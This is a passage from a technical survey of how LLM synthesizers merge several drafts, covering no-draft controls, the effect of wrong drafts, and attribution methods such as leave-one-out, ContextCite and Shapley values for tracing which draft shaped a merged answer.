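With one correct draft, merging beat a fresh solve by 24 points on average, but the difference was not statistically significant. The test counted how many problems favoured each condition, ignoring the size of the difference, and gave a p-value of 0.076 after correction for multiple comparisons. The threshold was 0.025 instead of the usual 0.05 because Farmanfarmaian had added the HMMT problems after an inconclusive result on AIME alone. The loss with all drafts wrong was only just significant, at 0.024, and is based on about 20 problems where the two conditions scored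 differently. The gain with two or more correct drafts was also significant, at 0.013.

In that last group the drafts clearly helped. Voting scored higher than merging and didn't need a synthesizer, though its lead could be chance (p = 0.18). Voting did badly when only one draft was correct, because a single right answer can win only if the other three drafts all give different answers and the tie-break favours it. Merging did far better in those cases, so the synthesizer did something more useful than count answers.

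The drafts' reasoning may have contributed less than the table suggests. The original scoring took the first answer in each response, which penalized responses that mentioned an intermediate value before the final one. Farmanfarmaian had not kept the original responses, so checking this meant generating 1,416 new ones. With the last answer scored instead, full drafts still beat no drafts by 24.2 points when at least two drafts were correct, and trailed by 15.9 when none was. But with at least two correct, the advantage of full drafts over answers alone fell from 16.1 points to 0.8. For those sets, seeing the right answer may account for all of the improvement.

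### Why wrong drafts lowered the score

The synthesizer may have copied wrong answers from the drafts. On the all-wrong AIME sets, 84.5% of its wrong answers matched one of the drafts, but so did 37.1% of the wrong answers written *without* drafts. On HMMT the figures were 89.2% and 50.6%. The same model wrote the drafts, and it evidently tends to repeat its mistakes. Anyone who traces answers by matching them to drafts needs a baseline like this, because a third to a half of these wrong answers would have matched without any copying.

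Farmanfarmaian also tried an off-topic placebo, replacing the drafts with similarly long solutions to other problems. In these runs, accuracy was 29.1% with no drafts, 17.3% with the real wrong drafts and 12.7% with the irrelevant ones. The difference between the real and the irrelevant drafts could be chance. Much of the loss may therefore come from giving the model a long prompt full of solutions, whatever they are about. Of the 192 wrong answers in the placebo runs, 104 matched an answer to one of the unrelated problems.

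The replacement test described earlier gives more direct evidence that displayed answers influence the model. Planted answers increased by 6.8 points (95% interval 2.3 to 11.8), which shows that the model copies some answers, at least when each draft's answer is in a separate field. This effect is too small to explain most of the matches, but in nearly every problem the original value also appeared earlier in some draft's reasoning, where the model could still use it instead of the planted one.

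These results come from one small model, on mathematics, in a single merging pass. The study also cut each draft off at its first answer, though the model had usually kept writing. Judging the original solutions by their last answer instead would have changed about a fifth of them from right to wrong or the reverse. The loss was still 9.9 points on the 178 sets where every original solution was wrong by both its first and last answers, but nobody has tested complete drafts. A version of the model trained for longer reasoning solved so many problems that only three supplied sets in which every draft was wrong, too few to tell whether wrong drafts hurt it.

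The study also does not show how often each row of the table occurs in practice, because Farmanfarmaian built the sets using the known answers. Someone running a merging system does not have those answers, so they cannot tell which row applies.

### Three claims that merging adds something

Training can make a synthesizer better at using drafts. Zhao, Aggarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The Majority is not always right*, trained a small model, AggLM-1.7B, to merge eight solutions at a time, rewarding it whenever its final answer was correct. In about two thirds of the training sets, the most common answer was wrong, so the model could not succeed by following the majority. On AIME 2025, single attempts by the untrained model scored 35.7%, voting 45.9%, merging without training 44.9% and merging with AggLM 50.0%.

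Zhao and colleagues did include a no-draft comparison, using another copy of the model that they trained both to solve problems and to merge solutions. On AIME 2025 it scored 38.9% alone and 49.4% with drafts, so the gain did not come simply from the model becoming better at mathematics. The evidence was even clearer when they gave AggLM drafts from a larger model, Qwen3-8B. AggLM then scored 79.7%, about twice what models of its size scored alone, so it could not have solved most of those problems without the drafts.

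These comparisons show that drafts helped overall, but Zhao and colleagues did not report a no-draft score for the all-wrong sets. At least one of the small model's eight drafts was right on 61.4% of the AIME problems, so selecting a correct draft could explain the whole gain. They present their example of a right answer from eight wrong drafts as combining useful strategies, but the model could easily have solved the problem afresh and then compared its answer with the drafts. In the printed reasoning, it gets 510 from its own calculation of an area, writes that "this is different from the other solutions" and reconsiders a draft's 508 before keeping its own answer.

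In *Compute as Teacher* (Jayalath, Goel and colleagues, 2026), Qwen3-4B merged eight drafts per problem on the MATH-500 mathematics benchmark. The merged answer differed from the majority answer on 4.8% of problems, and was right in 86.3% of those cases. On about 1% of problems, a merged answer was right even though all eight drafts were wrong.

To check whether the synthesizer was just making another attempt, Jayalath and colleagues gave it one draft instead of eight. It scored 80% with one draft, against 79% for the draft itself, and 85% with eight, against 81% for voting. This is good evidence that several drafts help. But the synthesizer was never tested without a draft, and the comparison doesn't show whether the drafts mattered for the 1%. If all the drafts were wrong on the same tenth of the problems, a fresh attempt would need to solve only a tenth of those to produce the same 1%.

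The synthesizer's prompt also omitted the original question, partly so that the synthesizer would not answer it directly. This makes solving the problem from scratch harder, but solutions often restate enough of a problem for a reader to infer the question. Adding the question back changed accuracy by only 0.4 points in an early test with another model.

Recombination and a fresh solve can overlap, as the worked example from Jayalath and colleagues shows. It defines F(z) = (z + i)/(z − i), starts from z₀ = 1/137 + i and applies F repeatedly to reach z₂₀₀₂. Applying F three times returns the starting value, and 2002 leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 3, so the answer is z₁ = 1 + 274i. The two drafts they quote both went wrong in the division that gives z₁. A synthesizer could take the method from a draft and solve only that division afresh. Jayalath and colleagues think the model would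 have struggled to find the method without the drafts, but they do not report testing this.

The third claim comes from Databricks' *KARL* (2026), which describes a model trained to search company documents and other collections. Several copies of the model answer a question independently, and the same model then reads their final answers and writes a merged one. On PMBench, a set of 57 questions about internal company notes, the merged answer was better than each of the five drafts 23.7% of the time.

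Recombination is more plausible here than in a mathematics problem, because a PMBench answer is a list of about ten facts. If two drafts each find six facts and some of them differ, the combined list has more facts than either draft. But the synthesizer can also search again while merging, so it may find a missing fact itself. *KARL* reports no control without drafts for its 23.7% figure. As a rough baseline, if the synthesizer ignored the drafts and made a sixth attempt of the same quality, that attempt would be the best of the six one time in six, or 16.7%, and less often if attempts tied. So much of the 23.7% could come from fresh solves. Running the merging step once without drafts and once without the search tool would help show how much.

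### Stronger models

Commercial models seem to suffer much less from wrong drafts. Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Contextual Drag*, ran the closest thing to a no-draft control on them. Eleven models solved problems with no draft, with one wrong draft and with two, and their instructions told them to verify each draft before writing a new solution. Cheng and colleagues kept only problems on which strong open models had produced both right and wrong answers, and took the drafts from those models. These are the scores of five of the models on the 13 AIME 2025 problems that qualified, averaged over 16 attempts at each:

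| Model | No draft | One wrong draft | Two wrong drafts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 94.2% | 90.4% | 92.3% |
| GPT-5 | 87.5% | 81.7% | 82.7% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 66.8% | 55.3% | 40.4% |
| Qwen3-32B | 54.8% | 31.3% | 31.3% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 51.9% | 18.8% | 20.7% |

GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro lost a few points here and none on some other competitions. They were also reading drafts by weaker models, whose mistakes may have been easier to spot than their own. When a strong synthesizer gives a right answer after reading wrong drafts, it would quite likely have reached that answer without them. The no-draft control matters more for such a model because it can nearly always solve the problem from scratch.

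Drafts can also influence an answer in ways that accuracy does not measure. Cheng and colleagues tested open models on the Game of 24, where a player combines four numbers with arithmetic to make 24. They represented each solution as a tree of operations and counted the edits needed to turn one tree into another. Solutions written after reading a wrong draft were closer to that draft than solutions written without it. The no-draft runs are again needed as a baseline, because two attempts at the same puzzle will share some steps anyway.

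A wrong answer can do more damage when the prompt does not present it as a draft to check. Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues (2026), in *Pigeonholing*, placed wrong answers in a chat, either as the user's suggestion or as the model's own earlier reply. They reported drops of 38% in mathematics and 40% in coding for a group of models that included Claude Sonnet 4.6, though these figures don't apply directly to merging drafts because the tests used conversations. They also found that models tend to repeat the approach of a correct program they have seen, even when other approaches would work, and a control that counted only right answers would not detect this.

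The 2026 evidence on merging in stronger models consists mostly of overall scores. In *LLMs Know When They Know, but Do Not Act on It*, Cao, Qin and colleagues (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 1,859 questions in science, coding and visual reasoning. Single attempts scored 48.3% and merging four attempts scored 53.7%, while at least one of the four was right on 60.5% of questions. The single attempts are an overall no-draft baseline, so the drafts helped on average. But Cao and colleagues do not break down the merged scores by the number of correct drafts, and selecting among the drafts could alone account for the gain.

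When their own system has made several attempts, it has the model pick one by number and copies that attempt's answer word for word, so the source of the answer is known. The system scored 56.9%, but it also chose when to make further attempts, so we can't conclude from the score that copying beats merging.

In the Standard Council study described earlier, Grok 4.6 did much worse without drafts, and the gap was too large to be explained by the model getting another try at the question. Nobody appears to have repeated Farmanfarmaian's full comparison, with answers-only runs and separate results for sets where every draft was wrong, on a leading model of late 2026.

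## Removing drafts and measuring the change

A control run without drafts shows whether the drafts as a group affected the final answer, but not which ones did. To find out which, a checker removes some of the drafts and measures how a particular sentence or claim in the answer changes.

### Leaving out one draft at a time

The simplest method is leave-one-out. It needs the saved prompt and a model that reports how probable each token is:

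1. Choose a sentence to trace, and keep the answer before it exactly as the synthesizer wrote it.
2. Compute the sentence's log-probability with all the drafts in the prompt.
3. Delete one draft, change nothing else, and compute the log-probability of the same sentence again.
4. Subtract the second number from the first to get the draft's score.
5. Put the draft back and repeat with each of the others.

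In symbols, for a sentence s, a question Q and a set of drafts D, the score of draft dᵢ is

log p(s | Q, D, answer so far) − log p(s | Q, D without dᵢ, answer so far).

The score is positive if the draft made the sentence more likely and negative if it made the sentence less likely. The model only computes the probability of each token in the existing sentence, so sampling adds no noise. Scoring four drafts takes five passes through the model, or four if the program saved the original probabilities.

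If the answer is a choice from a fixed list, the checker can compare the probability of the chosen option instead. *Jevidence* (2026) scores passages this way, then uses the scores to train a predictor that takes less compute and uses the model's attention as input.

The other approach is to regenerate the answer without the draft and compare the meanings of the two answers. Fixed-answer scores suit a first pass over many drafts or sentences because they take little compute and are repeatable. Regeneration is better when the claim has many possible wordings or depends on something earlier in the answer. It is also the only option when the checker wants to know why something is missing, since an omitted warning has no sentence to score. But regeneration takes repeated runs, and a person or another model has to judge whether two answers make the same claim. A sensible order is to find candidates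 with fixed-answer scores, then regenerate the answer a few times without the draft that seems to matter most.

### When two drafts contain the same claim

Suppose drafts A and B both contain a claim and draft C does not. The synthesizer makes the claim with probability 0.10 if it is given neither A nor B, 0.80 if it is given only one of them, and 0.90 if it is given both. Including C does not change these probabilities.

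Leave-one-out starts from the full set of drafts, where the probability is 0.90. Removing A alone lowers it to 0.80, an effect of 0.10. Removing B alone has the same effect, and removing C alone has none. Removing A and B together lowers the probability to 0.10, a loss of 0.80, so their individual effects understate how much they matter together.

Removing either A or B alone changes the probability by a factor of only 1.125, so neither would pass Cohen-Wang and colleagues' factor-of-two test for relevance. Removing both changes it by a factor of nine. If the claim is an invented figure, either draft alone could have put it into the answer, yet leave-one-out would show little effect from either.

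### Random deletions and a linear fit

ContextCite, the method that Cohen-Wang and colleagues introduced in 2024, deletes sources in random combinations, so some of its trials lack A and B at the same time. It works as follows:

1. Make a random list v of ones and zeros, with a one for each source to keep and a zero for each source to delete. Each source has an even chance of staying.
2. Compute f(v), the probability of the original statement when the prompt contains only the kept sources.
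3. Convert f(v) to its logit, ln(f(v) / (1 − f(v))).
4. Repeat, typically 32 times or more, and fit the equation logit f(v) ≈ b + w₁v₁ + … + w_d v_d, where d is the number of sources.
5. Use each weight w as that source's score.

The logit maps probabilities, which lie between 0 and 1, onto the whole number line. A probability of 0.5 becomes 0, while 0.9 becomes 2.20 and 0.1 becomes −2.20. This suits a linear equation, whose weights can add up to any number.

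Three drafts have only eight possible combinations, so a checker can run them all. An ordinary linear fit to the eight results gives weights of 2.20 for A, 2.20 for B, and 0 for C, with b = −1.50. The rows below hold with or without C.

| Drafts in the prompt | Actual probability | Actual logit | Fitted logit | Fitted probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither A nor B | 0.10 | −2.20 | −1.50 | 0.18 |
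| One of A and B | 0.80 | 1.39 | 0.69 | 0.67 |
| Both A and B | 0.90 | 2.20 | 2.89 | 0.95 |

A's weight is the average logit with A minus the average without it. With A, the average of 1.39 and 2.20 is 1.79. Without A, the average of −2.20 and 1.39 is −0.41. A's weight is therefore 2.20, compared with 0.81 for leave-one-out on the same scale. The fitted weight is larger because B was absent from half of the trials.

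The predictions are still inaccurate because a linear equation treats the second copy of a claim as adding as much as the first, when here the first copy has most of the effect. The error grows with more copies. Suppose four drafts contain the claim, and its probability is 0.90 if the synthesizer sees any of them and 0.10 if it sees none. Leave-one-out then gives every draft a score of zero. A linear fit to the log-odds over all sixteen combinations gives each draft a weight of only 0.55, and predicts a probability of 0.70, instead of 0.10, with none of them in the prompt. Cohen-Wang and colleagues expected that repeated information might make their linear equation inaccurate. They suggest testing its predictions on a few held-out deletions before trusting the weights. Shapley values are another way to divide credit between overlapping drafts.

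Running every combination is practical for a handful of whole drafts, since four drafts need 16 runs and eight need 256, but it is impractical for sentences. To handle sentences, ContextCite uses LASSO instead of an ordinary fit. LASSO minimizes the prediction error plus a penalty proportional to the sum of the weights' absolute values, which pushes most weights to exactly zero. This works well if only a few sources matter, which Cohen-Wang and colleagues found is usually true for a single statement. In one of their examples, 32 deletions were enough for a context of 98 sentences, whereas an ordinary fit would need at least one trial for each unknown weight.

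Cohen-Wang and colleagues estimate that 32 deletions take 32 times as much compute as generating the response. The deletions can run in parallel. The same deletions can be used to trace every statement in the answer, so tracing a second statement takes almost no extra compute.

### Testing the scores

Cohen-Wang and colleagues test a set of scores in two ways. The *top-k drop* measures how much the statement's log-probability falls when the k highest-scoring sources go:

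log p(s | all sources) − log p(s | all sources except the top k).

A bigger drop means the method found more influential sources. The *linear datamodeling score*, or LDS, tests whether a method's scores predict the effects of random deletions. For each deletion, the tester adds up the scores of the remaining sources. The LDS is the rank correlation between these sums and the statement's actual probabilities after the deletions, so a method gets 1 if it puts all the deletions in the right order.

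The original tests used two small models from 2024, Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-mini, on up to 1,000 examples from each of three datasets, two of question answering and one of news summaries. With 32 deletions, ContextCite matched or beat leave-one-out, attention weights, gradients and text similarity on both measures. A smaller test on Llama-3-70B gave similar results.

Neither measure would reveal the problem with A and B, though. Leave-one-out scores A and B 0.10 each and the third draft 0, while the linear fit scores them 2.20, 2.20 and 0. Both methods rank the drafts the same way, so their top-k drops are identical. Both also put all eight combinations in the right order, so each gets a perfect LDS. A checker who read the leave-one-out scores as effect sizes would still badly underestimate the combined effect of A and B.

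Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026), in *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, repeated the two tests on Llama-3-8B and two 2025 models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B. ContextCite's LDS ranged from 0.77 to 0.97 across three datasets. AttriBoT, a fast approximation of leave-one-out, scored between 0.75 and 0.94. On the top-1 drop, ContextCite did better with Llama-3-8B, AttriBoT did far better with Qwen3-8B, and the two were nearly level with Qwen3-32B. No method can beat exact leave-one-out at k = 1, because it picks the source whose removal causes the largest drop. AttriBoT's weaker result with Llama-3-8B must therefore come from its approximations or from the way the study set it up.

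Trinh and colleagues object that both measures favour methods built on deletion, since the measures also work by deleting text. They added a test of accuracy on multiple-choice questions about cybersecurity, each with six relevant passages. With Qwen3-32B, the passage that ContextCite ranked first alone recovered 57% of the accuracy gained from the full set of passages. Removing that passage from the full set lost only 7% of that gain. AttriBoT's figures were 56% and 7%. This resembles the A and B example, since a passage can be nearly enough by itself, yet removing it can make little difference when the other passages make up for its absence.

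### Making leave-one-out cheaper

Leave-one-out takes a lot of compute when the sources are sentences, because each sentence needs its own pass through the model. In *AttriBoT*, Liu, Kandpal and Raffel (2024) offer four shortcuts, which they tested on two large open models from 2024, Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B. The figures below are for Llama.

| Shortcut | How it works | Gain in speed | Accuracy |
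|---|---|---|---|
| Reuse stored computation | Keep the model's keys and values for all text before the deleted source | 2 times in theory, 1.6 times measured | The same, apart from rounding |
| Test paragraphs first | Delete whole paragraphs, then test sentences only in the highest-scoring ones | Up to roughly the number of sentences in a paragraph | Paragraph scores had a 0.97 correlation with the sum of their sentences' scores |
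| Use a smaller model | Have a small model of the same family score the large model's answer | About the ratio of the two models' sizes | Correlation of 0.94 with an 8-billion-parameter model, 0.88 with a 1-billion one |
| Shortlist with a smaller model | Let the small model pick candidates, then score those with the large one | Close to the same ratio for long prompts | A shortlist of ten from the 8-billion-parameter model caught 85% of the unusually influential sources |

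Suppose four drafts have 50 sentences each, in paragraphs of ten. Exact leave-one-out runs the model 200 times on 199 sentences each time, or 39,800 sentences. Testing the 20 paragraphs first takes 20 runs on 190 sentences each, or 3,800. Keeping the best two paragraphs and testing their 20 sentences adds 20 runs on 19 sentences each, or 380. The total is 4,180 sentences, about 9.5 times fewer than exact leave-one-out.

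Together, the shortcuts made scoring more than 300 times faster than exact leave-one-out, so tracing a response took about a thirtieth of the time needed to generate it. The results were still closer to exact leave-one-out than ContextCite's were with a similar amount of computation, although this comparison favours a method designed to imitate leave-one-out.

Some of these shortcuts are risky for merged drafts. If two paragraphs make the same claim, deleting either one changes little, so the paragraph test may discard both before anyone looks at their sentences. Liu and colleagues strongly recommend removing duplicates from the input first. That is reasonable for retrieved documents, but with drafts the checker also wants to understand the duplication. It seems better to keep the duplicates in the prompt, group the passages that make the same claim, and delete each group as a unit.

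A smaller model may also have learned fewer facts in training. If it lacks a fact that the synthesizer learned, it will depend on the draft for that fact, and the measurement will overstate the draft's influence. The high correlations suggest that this is not a big problem on average, but they don't rule it out for a particular claim.

In *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution*, Liaw, Mehta and colleagues (2026) claim mathematical guarantees for a newer method. Instead of deleting tokens, it reduces the model's attention to them by adjustable amounts. Backpropagation, the standard way of computing gradients, gives the effect of slightly reducing attention to each token, for all tokens at once. The effect of removing attention entirely can differ, so the algorithm estimates the necessary corrections by reducing attention to many tokens together in random proportions. It then individually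 tests the few tokens whose estimates look least reliable.

The number of model evaluations depends on the error the user will accept, not on the length of the prompt. For an error of about ε, it grows in proportion to √log(1/ε)/ε. Liaw and colleagues also prove that no algorithm with the same kind of access can improve on this by more than a constant factor. The guarantee assumes that the corrections shrink quickly as they become more complex. Liaw and colleagues checked this assumption only on Llama-3.2-1B, a very small model from 2024. The method also needs access to the model's internals. Because it estimates leave-one-out scores, it would still give A and B almost no credit.

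### What a low score can mean

A high score is fairly good evidence that a draft influenced a sentence, but a low score is harder to interpret. In one of Cohen-Wang and colleagues' examples, Llama-3-8B is given an encyclopaedia article about the Australian politician Robert Askin and asked which party he represented. It correctly answers the Liberal Party, yet the highest-scoring sentence in the article gets only 0.04, compared with 34.3 for the top sentence in an example about a news story. The model may have been able to answer without the article, or the article may mention Askin's party so often that removing any one sentence has little effect.

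Repetition is common enough to distort results from current models. In *One Fact, Many Places*, Yuan, Yao and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-6.1 Sol and three smaller models questions about long documents in which the needed fact appeared more than once, then hid parts of the document and asked again. GPT-6.1 Sol answered 32 of these questions correctly with nothing hidden. It still got 30 right when they hid the location that the benchmark listed as the source, but only 17 when they hid every copy they knew of. So for 13 of the 32, hiding one location would have falsely suggested that the answer didn't depend on the fact in the document. Across the four models, this happened with 41 to 56% of the correct answers.

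For merged drafts, this means finding every draft that contains a claim and removing them together. Yuan and colleagues tried finding the copies automatically, and hiding those copies had 78% of the effect of hiding all the copies they had marked. But removing every copy shows only that the answer depended on the claim. If drafts A and B both state it, no combination of deletions can show which one the model read it from. This often doesn't matter, because a checker who finds a false claim will want to correct it in both drafts.

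Sengupta, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Context Dependence and Reliability in Autoregressive Language Models*, propose a score that measures only what a source adds to all the others, so repeating a statement does not raise its importance. They prove that exact duplicates each score zero. This conflicts with their own example, in which two people tell someone looking for a café to turn left, and the score is supposed to credit the first and ignore the second. Scoring both zero may be useful for deciding what to cut from a prompt, but someone checking the answer would find no source for the left turn.

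The model's own knowledge has a similar effect. Trinh and colleagues ranked passages by influence, trained the models on some of them, and ranked the passages again. The rankings changed considerably, with an overlap of 0.34 to 0.56, where 1 means identical. Scores from ContextCite and AttriBoT also tended to fall after the training, because the models relied less on the same passages.

A draft can also get a low score when the model did use it, because the model may fill the gap from memory once the draft is removed. In *Cited but Unused*, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) changed a fact instead of deleting it. They replaced a value, usually a date, throughout the passages and asked the question again. They counted the claim as coming from the passages if the model gave the new value, and from memory if it kept the old one. Qwen2.5-7B could produce the value without any passages for 220 claims,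 and it followed the altered text in 191 of them. Deletion could easily have missed the passages' influence on those 191 claims.

They then checked whether deletion scores could separate the two groups of claims. They used AUROC, the chance of correctly ranking a random pair of claims, one from each group, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Leave-one-out scored between 0.54 and 0.67 on six small models from 2024. ContextCite, with 64 deletions on Qwen2.5-7B, scored 0.51. Removing all the passages at once and scoring only the token that carried the disputed value did better, averaging 0.79, compared with 0.67 when the whole sentence was scored. Scoring that token separately is therefore worthwhile when the claim is a date or a figure.

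These results don't invalidate the deletion scores, because deletion measures how much the claim needed a passage, while substitution measures whether the claim changes when the passage's content does. For an invented figure in a draft, substitution is probably the more useful test. It involves changing the figure to another equally plausible one, rerunning the merge, and checking whether the answer changes to match. The old figure has to be replaced everywhere it appears. Abbas and colleagues at first left the old values in the passages' titles, which roughly doubled the number of claims that seemed to come from memory. Even if a model follows the draft when it contradicts the model's memory, substitution can't show which of the two the model relied on when they agreed.

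### Practical problems with deletion

Deleting text can leave a prompt that a synthesizer would not normally receive. Cohen-Wang and colleagues give the example "John lives in Boston. Charlie lives in New York. He sometimes visits San Francisco." Removing the middle sentence changes "he" from Charlie to John. Removing a whole draft avoids most of these problems, but the instructions may still mention four drafts when there are three, or another draft may contain a reply to the missing one. A checker can correct the numbering, or insert a neutral placeholder of similar length and see whether the score changes.

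ContextCite deletes sentences at random. With four drafts of 50 sentences each, a typical trial keeps about 25 scattered sentences from each draft. ContextCite's weights therefore describe how the model responds to fragments of the drafts, which may differ from how it responds to a complete argument. Removing whole drafts or whole steps is safer than removing individual sentences, especially for long reasoning.

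As in the earlier bridge and tunnel example, a sentence's score may not reflect a draft's influence if the draft's content already appears earlier in the answer. The checker can score a repeated claim at its first appearance. If a later statement follows from an earlier one without repeating it, as an age follows from a birth date, the checker can score the whole passage together or regenerate the answer from the beginning.

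Sengupta and colleagues warn that reordering or rewording the context can shift scores even when the output stays the same. Deleting the first of four drafts also moves the other three up, so the score combines the effect of losing that draft's content with the effect of changing the others' positions. Repeating the test with the drafts in a few different orders shows how much the scores depend on position, but explaining the original answer still requires the scores from the original order.

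Regenerating answers adds sampling noise. In the A and B example, the claim appears in 90% of answers with all the drafts and in 80% without A. A checker would need about 100 runs of each prompt for that 10-point gap to reach twice its standard error. Removing both drafts produces an 80-point gap, which a handful of runs would usually reveal. Confirming a small effect by regeneration therefore takes many more runs than confirming the large effect of removing a whole group of matching drafts.

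Abbas and colleagues note that leading closed models do not expose the token probabilities they needed to measure with and without the passages, which rules out exact leave-one-out and ContextCite. The checker can still regenerate the answer if they have the drafts and can rerun the merge. Yuan and colleagues used regeneration with GPT-6.1 Sol, hiding text from the model and asking again. An open model could also score the closed model's answer. Liu and colleagues tried something similar, using Mistral 7B in place of the Llama and Qwen models, and it was somewhat less accurate than a small model from the same family. A closed synthesizer provides no exact scores for checking the open model's results, so the open model's results are best treated as suggestions about which drafts to remove in a real rerun.

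## Sharing credit among drafts that overlap or build on each other

Removing drafts one at a time gives too little credit to drafts that repeat each other. In the earlier example, drafts A and B contained a claim and C did not. Removing both A and B lowers the claim's probability by 0.80, but the drops from removing one draft at a time add up to only 0.20. One solution is to divide the full 0.80 among the drafts by a fixed rule, usually the Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953 for sharing out the proceeds of joint work.

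### Averaging over every order

Suppose the synthesizer starts with no drafts and receives them one at a time. If A arrives before B, it raises the probability of the claim from 0.10 to 0.80, a gain of 0.70. If A arrives after B, the gain is only 0.10, from 0.80 to 0.90. A's Shapley value is its average gain over all six orders in which three drafts can arrive. A comes before B in three of them, so its value is (3 × 0.70 + 3 × 0.10) / 6 = 0.40. B's value is also 0.40 and C's is 0, and the three values add up to 0.80, the total gain from all the drafts.

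These orders are only a way of averaging. In the actual test prompts, some drafts are missing and the rest keep their original sequence.

In symbols, let N be the set of n drafts, and let U(S) be the gain in probability when the synthesizer receives only the drafts in S, compared with receiving none. The Shapley value of draft i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ U(S with i added) − U(S) ],

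where the sum runs over every set S of drafts that does not contain i. The part with the factorials is the fraction of orders in which exactly the drafts in S come before i.

Shapley proved that this is the only rule with four properties, known as axioms:

- *Efficiency*: the shares add up to the total gain.
- *Symmetry*: two drafts get equal shares if each would add the same amount to any set of the other drafts.
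- *Null player*: a draft that never changes anything gets zero.
- *Linearity*: if U is a weighted sum of two measures, each draft's share is the same weighted sum of its shares under those two measures.

Leave-one-out scores and, in general, ContextCite's weights lack the first property. In the example of four drafts with the same claim, a linear fit gave each draft a weight of 0.55, for a total of 2.20, but supplying the drafts raised the log-odds by 4.39. The Shapley values for the log-odds are 1.10 each and account for the full increase. Calculating them takes no extra model runs if the checker has already tested every combination of drafts.

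### What equal shares leave out

The symmetry axiom makes the shares for A and B equal. The shares measure how much the two drafts mattered together, but like other results based on deletion, they cannot show which draft the synthesizer took the claim from.

They also don't show where an error began. If A invented a sales figure and B copied it, both get 0.40 as long as B's version has the same effect as A's. *Generalized Priority-Aware Shapley Value* calls this weakness a copier attack, because people paid by Shapley value could take half of a colleague's pay by copying their work. The copy and the original get equal shares because the Shapley value averages over the orders in which the copy arrives first as well as those in which it arrives second. *Who Gets the Reward & Who Gets the Blame?* (Yang, Mallick and colleagues, 2025), a theoretical proposal for training teams of agents, argues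 that duplicated work earns almost no credit, but this is true only of a copy that arrives after the original.

Copying also dilutes each draft's share. If n drafts contain a claim, and any one of them is enough to raise its probability from 0.10 to 0.90, each gets 0.80/n. With eight drafts, each gets 0.10, and a checker who read the drafts in order of their shares could reach the most widely repeated error last. Ye and Yoganarasimhan (2026), in *Fair Document Valuation in LLM Summaries via Shapley Values*, consider this dilution an advantage. They want to pay people whose writing is used in AI summaries, and smaller shares for repeated content encourage people to write something new. Someone looking for an error should instead add up the shares of all the drafts that contain it, which here gives 0.80 however many copies there are.

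### When one draft was written from another

So far B's text has stayed fixed. But suppose the model that wrote B had read A and took the claim from it. Deleting A from the synthesizer's prompt is a *direct* intervention, which changes only what the synthesizer reads and leaves A's influence on B in place. An *upstream* intervention removes A from the whole run, so the program must write B again without A before merging. If the new B lacks the claim, the claim's probability in the final answer falls to 0.10. If the new B makes the claim half the time, that probability falls to 0.45, the average of 0.80 with the claim in B and 0.10 without it.

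A direct intervention shows whether the synthesizer needed A's own text to produce the claim, given everything else in the prompt. It is the right test of whether dropping A before the merge would have kept the claim out. In this case, it would not have. An upstream intervention shows whether the claim would have reached the answer if A had never existed, which is closer to what people mean when they ask where an error came from.

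The choice also changes the Shapley values. If B would not contain the claim had it been written without A, supplying B alone leaves the probability at 0.10. A now adds 0.70 when it comes first and 0.80 when it comes second, so its average is 0.75, and B's average is 0.05. The table compares these values with the others for the same example, including a version that always counts A before B.

| Method | A | B | C |
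|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out, direct | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0 |
| Leave-one-out, upstream | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0 |
| Shapley value, direct | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0 |
| Shapley value, direct, A always before B | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0 |
| Shapley value, upstream | 0.75 | 0.05 | 0 |

Upstream tests take more work because every draft that depended on the missing one needs a new model call. The new drafts will also differ by chance. Yang and colleagues propose, but have not tested, replaying the original run up to the removed agent's first turn and regenerating only what follows, with fixed random seeds. They use Shapley values only for successful runs. When a run fails, they look for the first error instead of dividing the blame, and they reward later messages that tried to repair it.

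In a layered system such as mixture-of-agents, the last call does not receive the earliest drafts, so a checker cannot delete them from its prompt and has to intervene in an earlier call. The log records which calls received each draft, so the checker can tell which calls to rerun.

### Giving priority to the earlier draft

If the log records that B's author read A, a checker can average only over orders in which A comes first. This comes close to the upstream result without rerunning B, and gives the 0.70 and 0.10 in the table. The method keeps all four axioms except symmetry.

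Earlier methods of this kind excluded orders that broke a priority, so they could not handle circular priorities. *Generalized Priority-Aware Shapley Value* makes such orders less likely instead. In its simplest form, the probability of an order is proportional to exp(−βV), where V is the total weight of the priorities it breaks and β sets the strength of the penalty. With one priority of weight 1, for A over B, a β of 0 gives the ordinary shares of 0.40 each. A β of 1 gives A 0.54 and B 0.26, and a very large β gives them 0.70 and 0.10. The full formula also gives each contributor a separate weight, which can reflect trust or cost, for example.

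Putting the source first helps only when the drafts duplicate each other. If the answer needs one number from draft A and another from draft B, and neither number has any effect alone, whichever draft comes last gets all the credit, so always putting A first gives A nothing. Similarly, in the paper's simulations, moving half of the contributors later in the order raised their credit when a reward required every member of a set, and lowered it when any one member was enough.

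The main experiment used stored answers from 20 older models, including GPT-4, to the 80 two-part questions in the MT-Bench benchmark. For each subset of models, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B merged their answers using the merge-leaning prompt described earlier, then scored the result from 1 to 10. Merging and scoring both parts of all 80 questions took 320 calls per subset. The study compared 19 settings of the priorities. Storing results and reusing orders cut the number of subsets from 380,000 to 70,511, which still meant about 22.6 million calls.

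With no priorities, GPT-4 came first with a share of 1.26 points. Strong priorities based on users' votes between pairs of models raised its share to 6.85. Adding an equally strong preference for open models dropped GPT-4 to fourth place with 1.05. The subset scores were the same throughout, so these changes came entirely from the priorities.

In this experiment, no model had read another's answer, and users' votes measured only which answers people liked, so the results don't show whether the method can identify a copied draft. Priorities for drafts should come from the log. A draft can draw only on texts that already existed, so these priorities can't be circular, and a checker who trusts the log can exclude the impossible orders. The softer penalty is more useful when someone suspects copying but the log is incomplete.

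### Finding dependencies in a single run

*Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Jiang, Zhu and Zhu, 2026) avoids reruns by analysing the text of one run. A language model starts from the points in the final answer that earn marks and traces each one back through the earlier messages. It labels each statement as new, preserved from an earlier text, or derived from earlier statements, and a program records which agent made each step.

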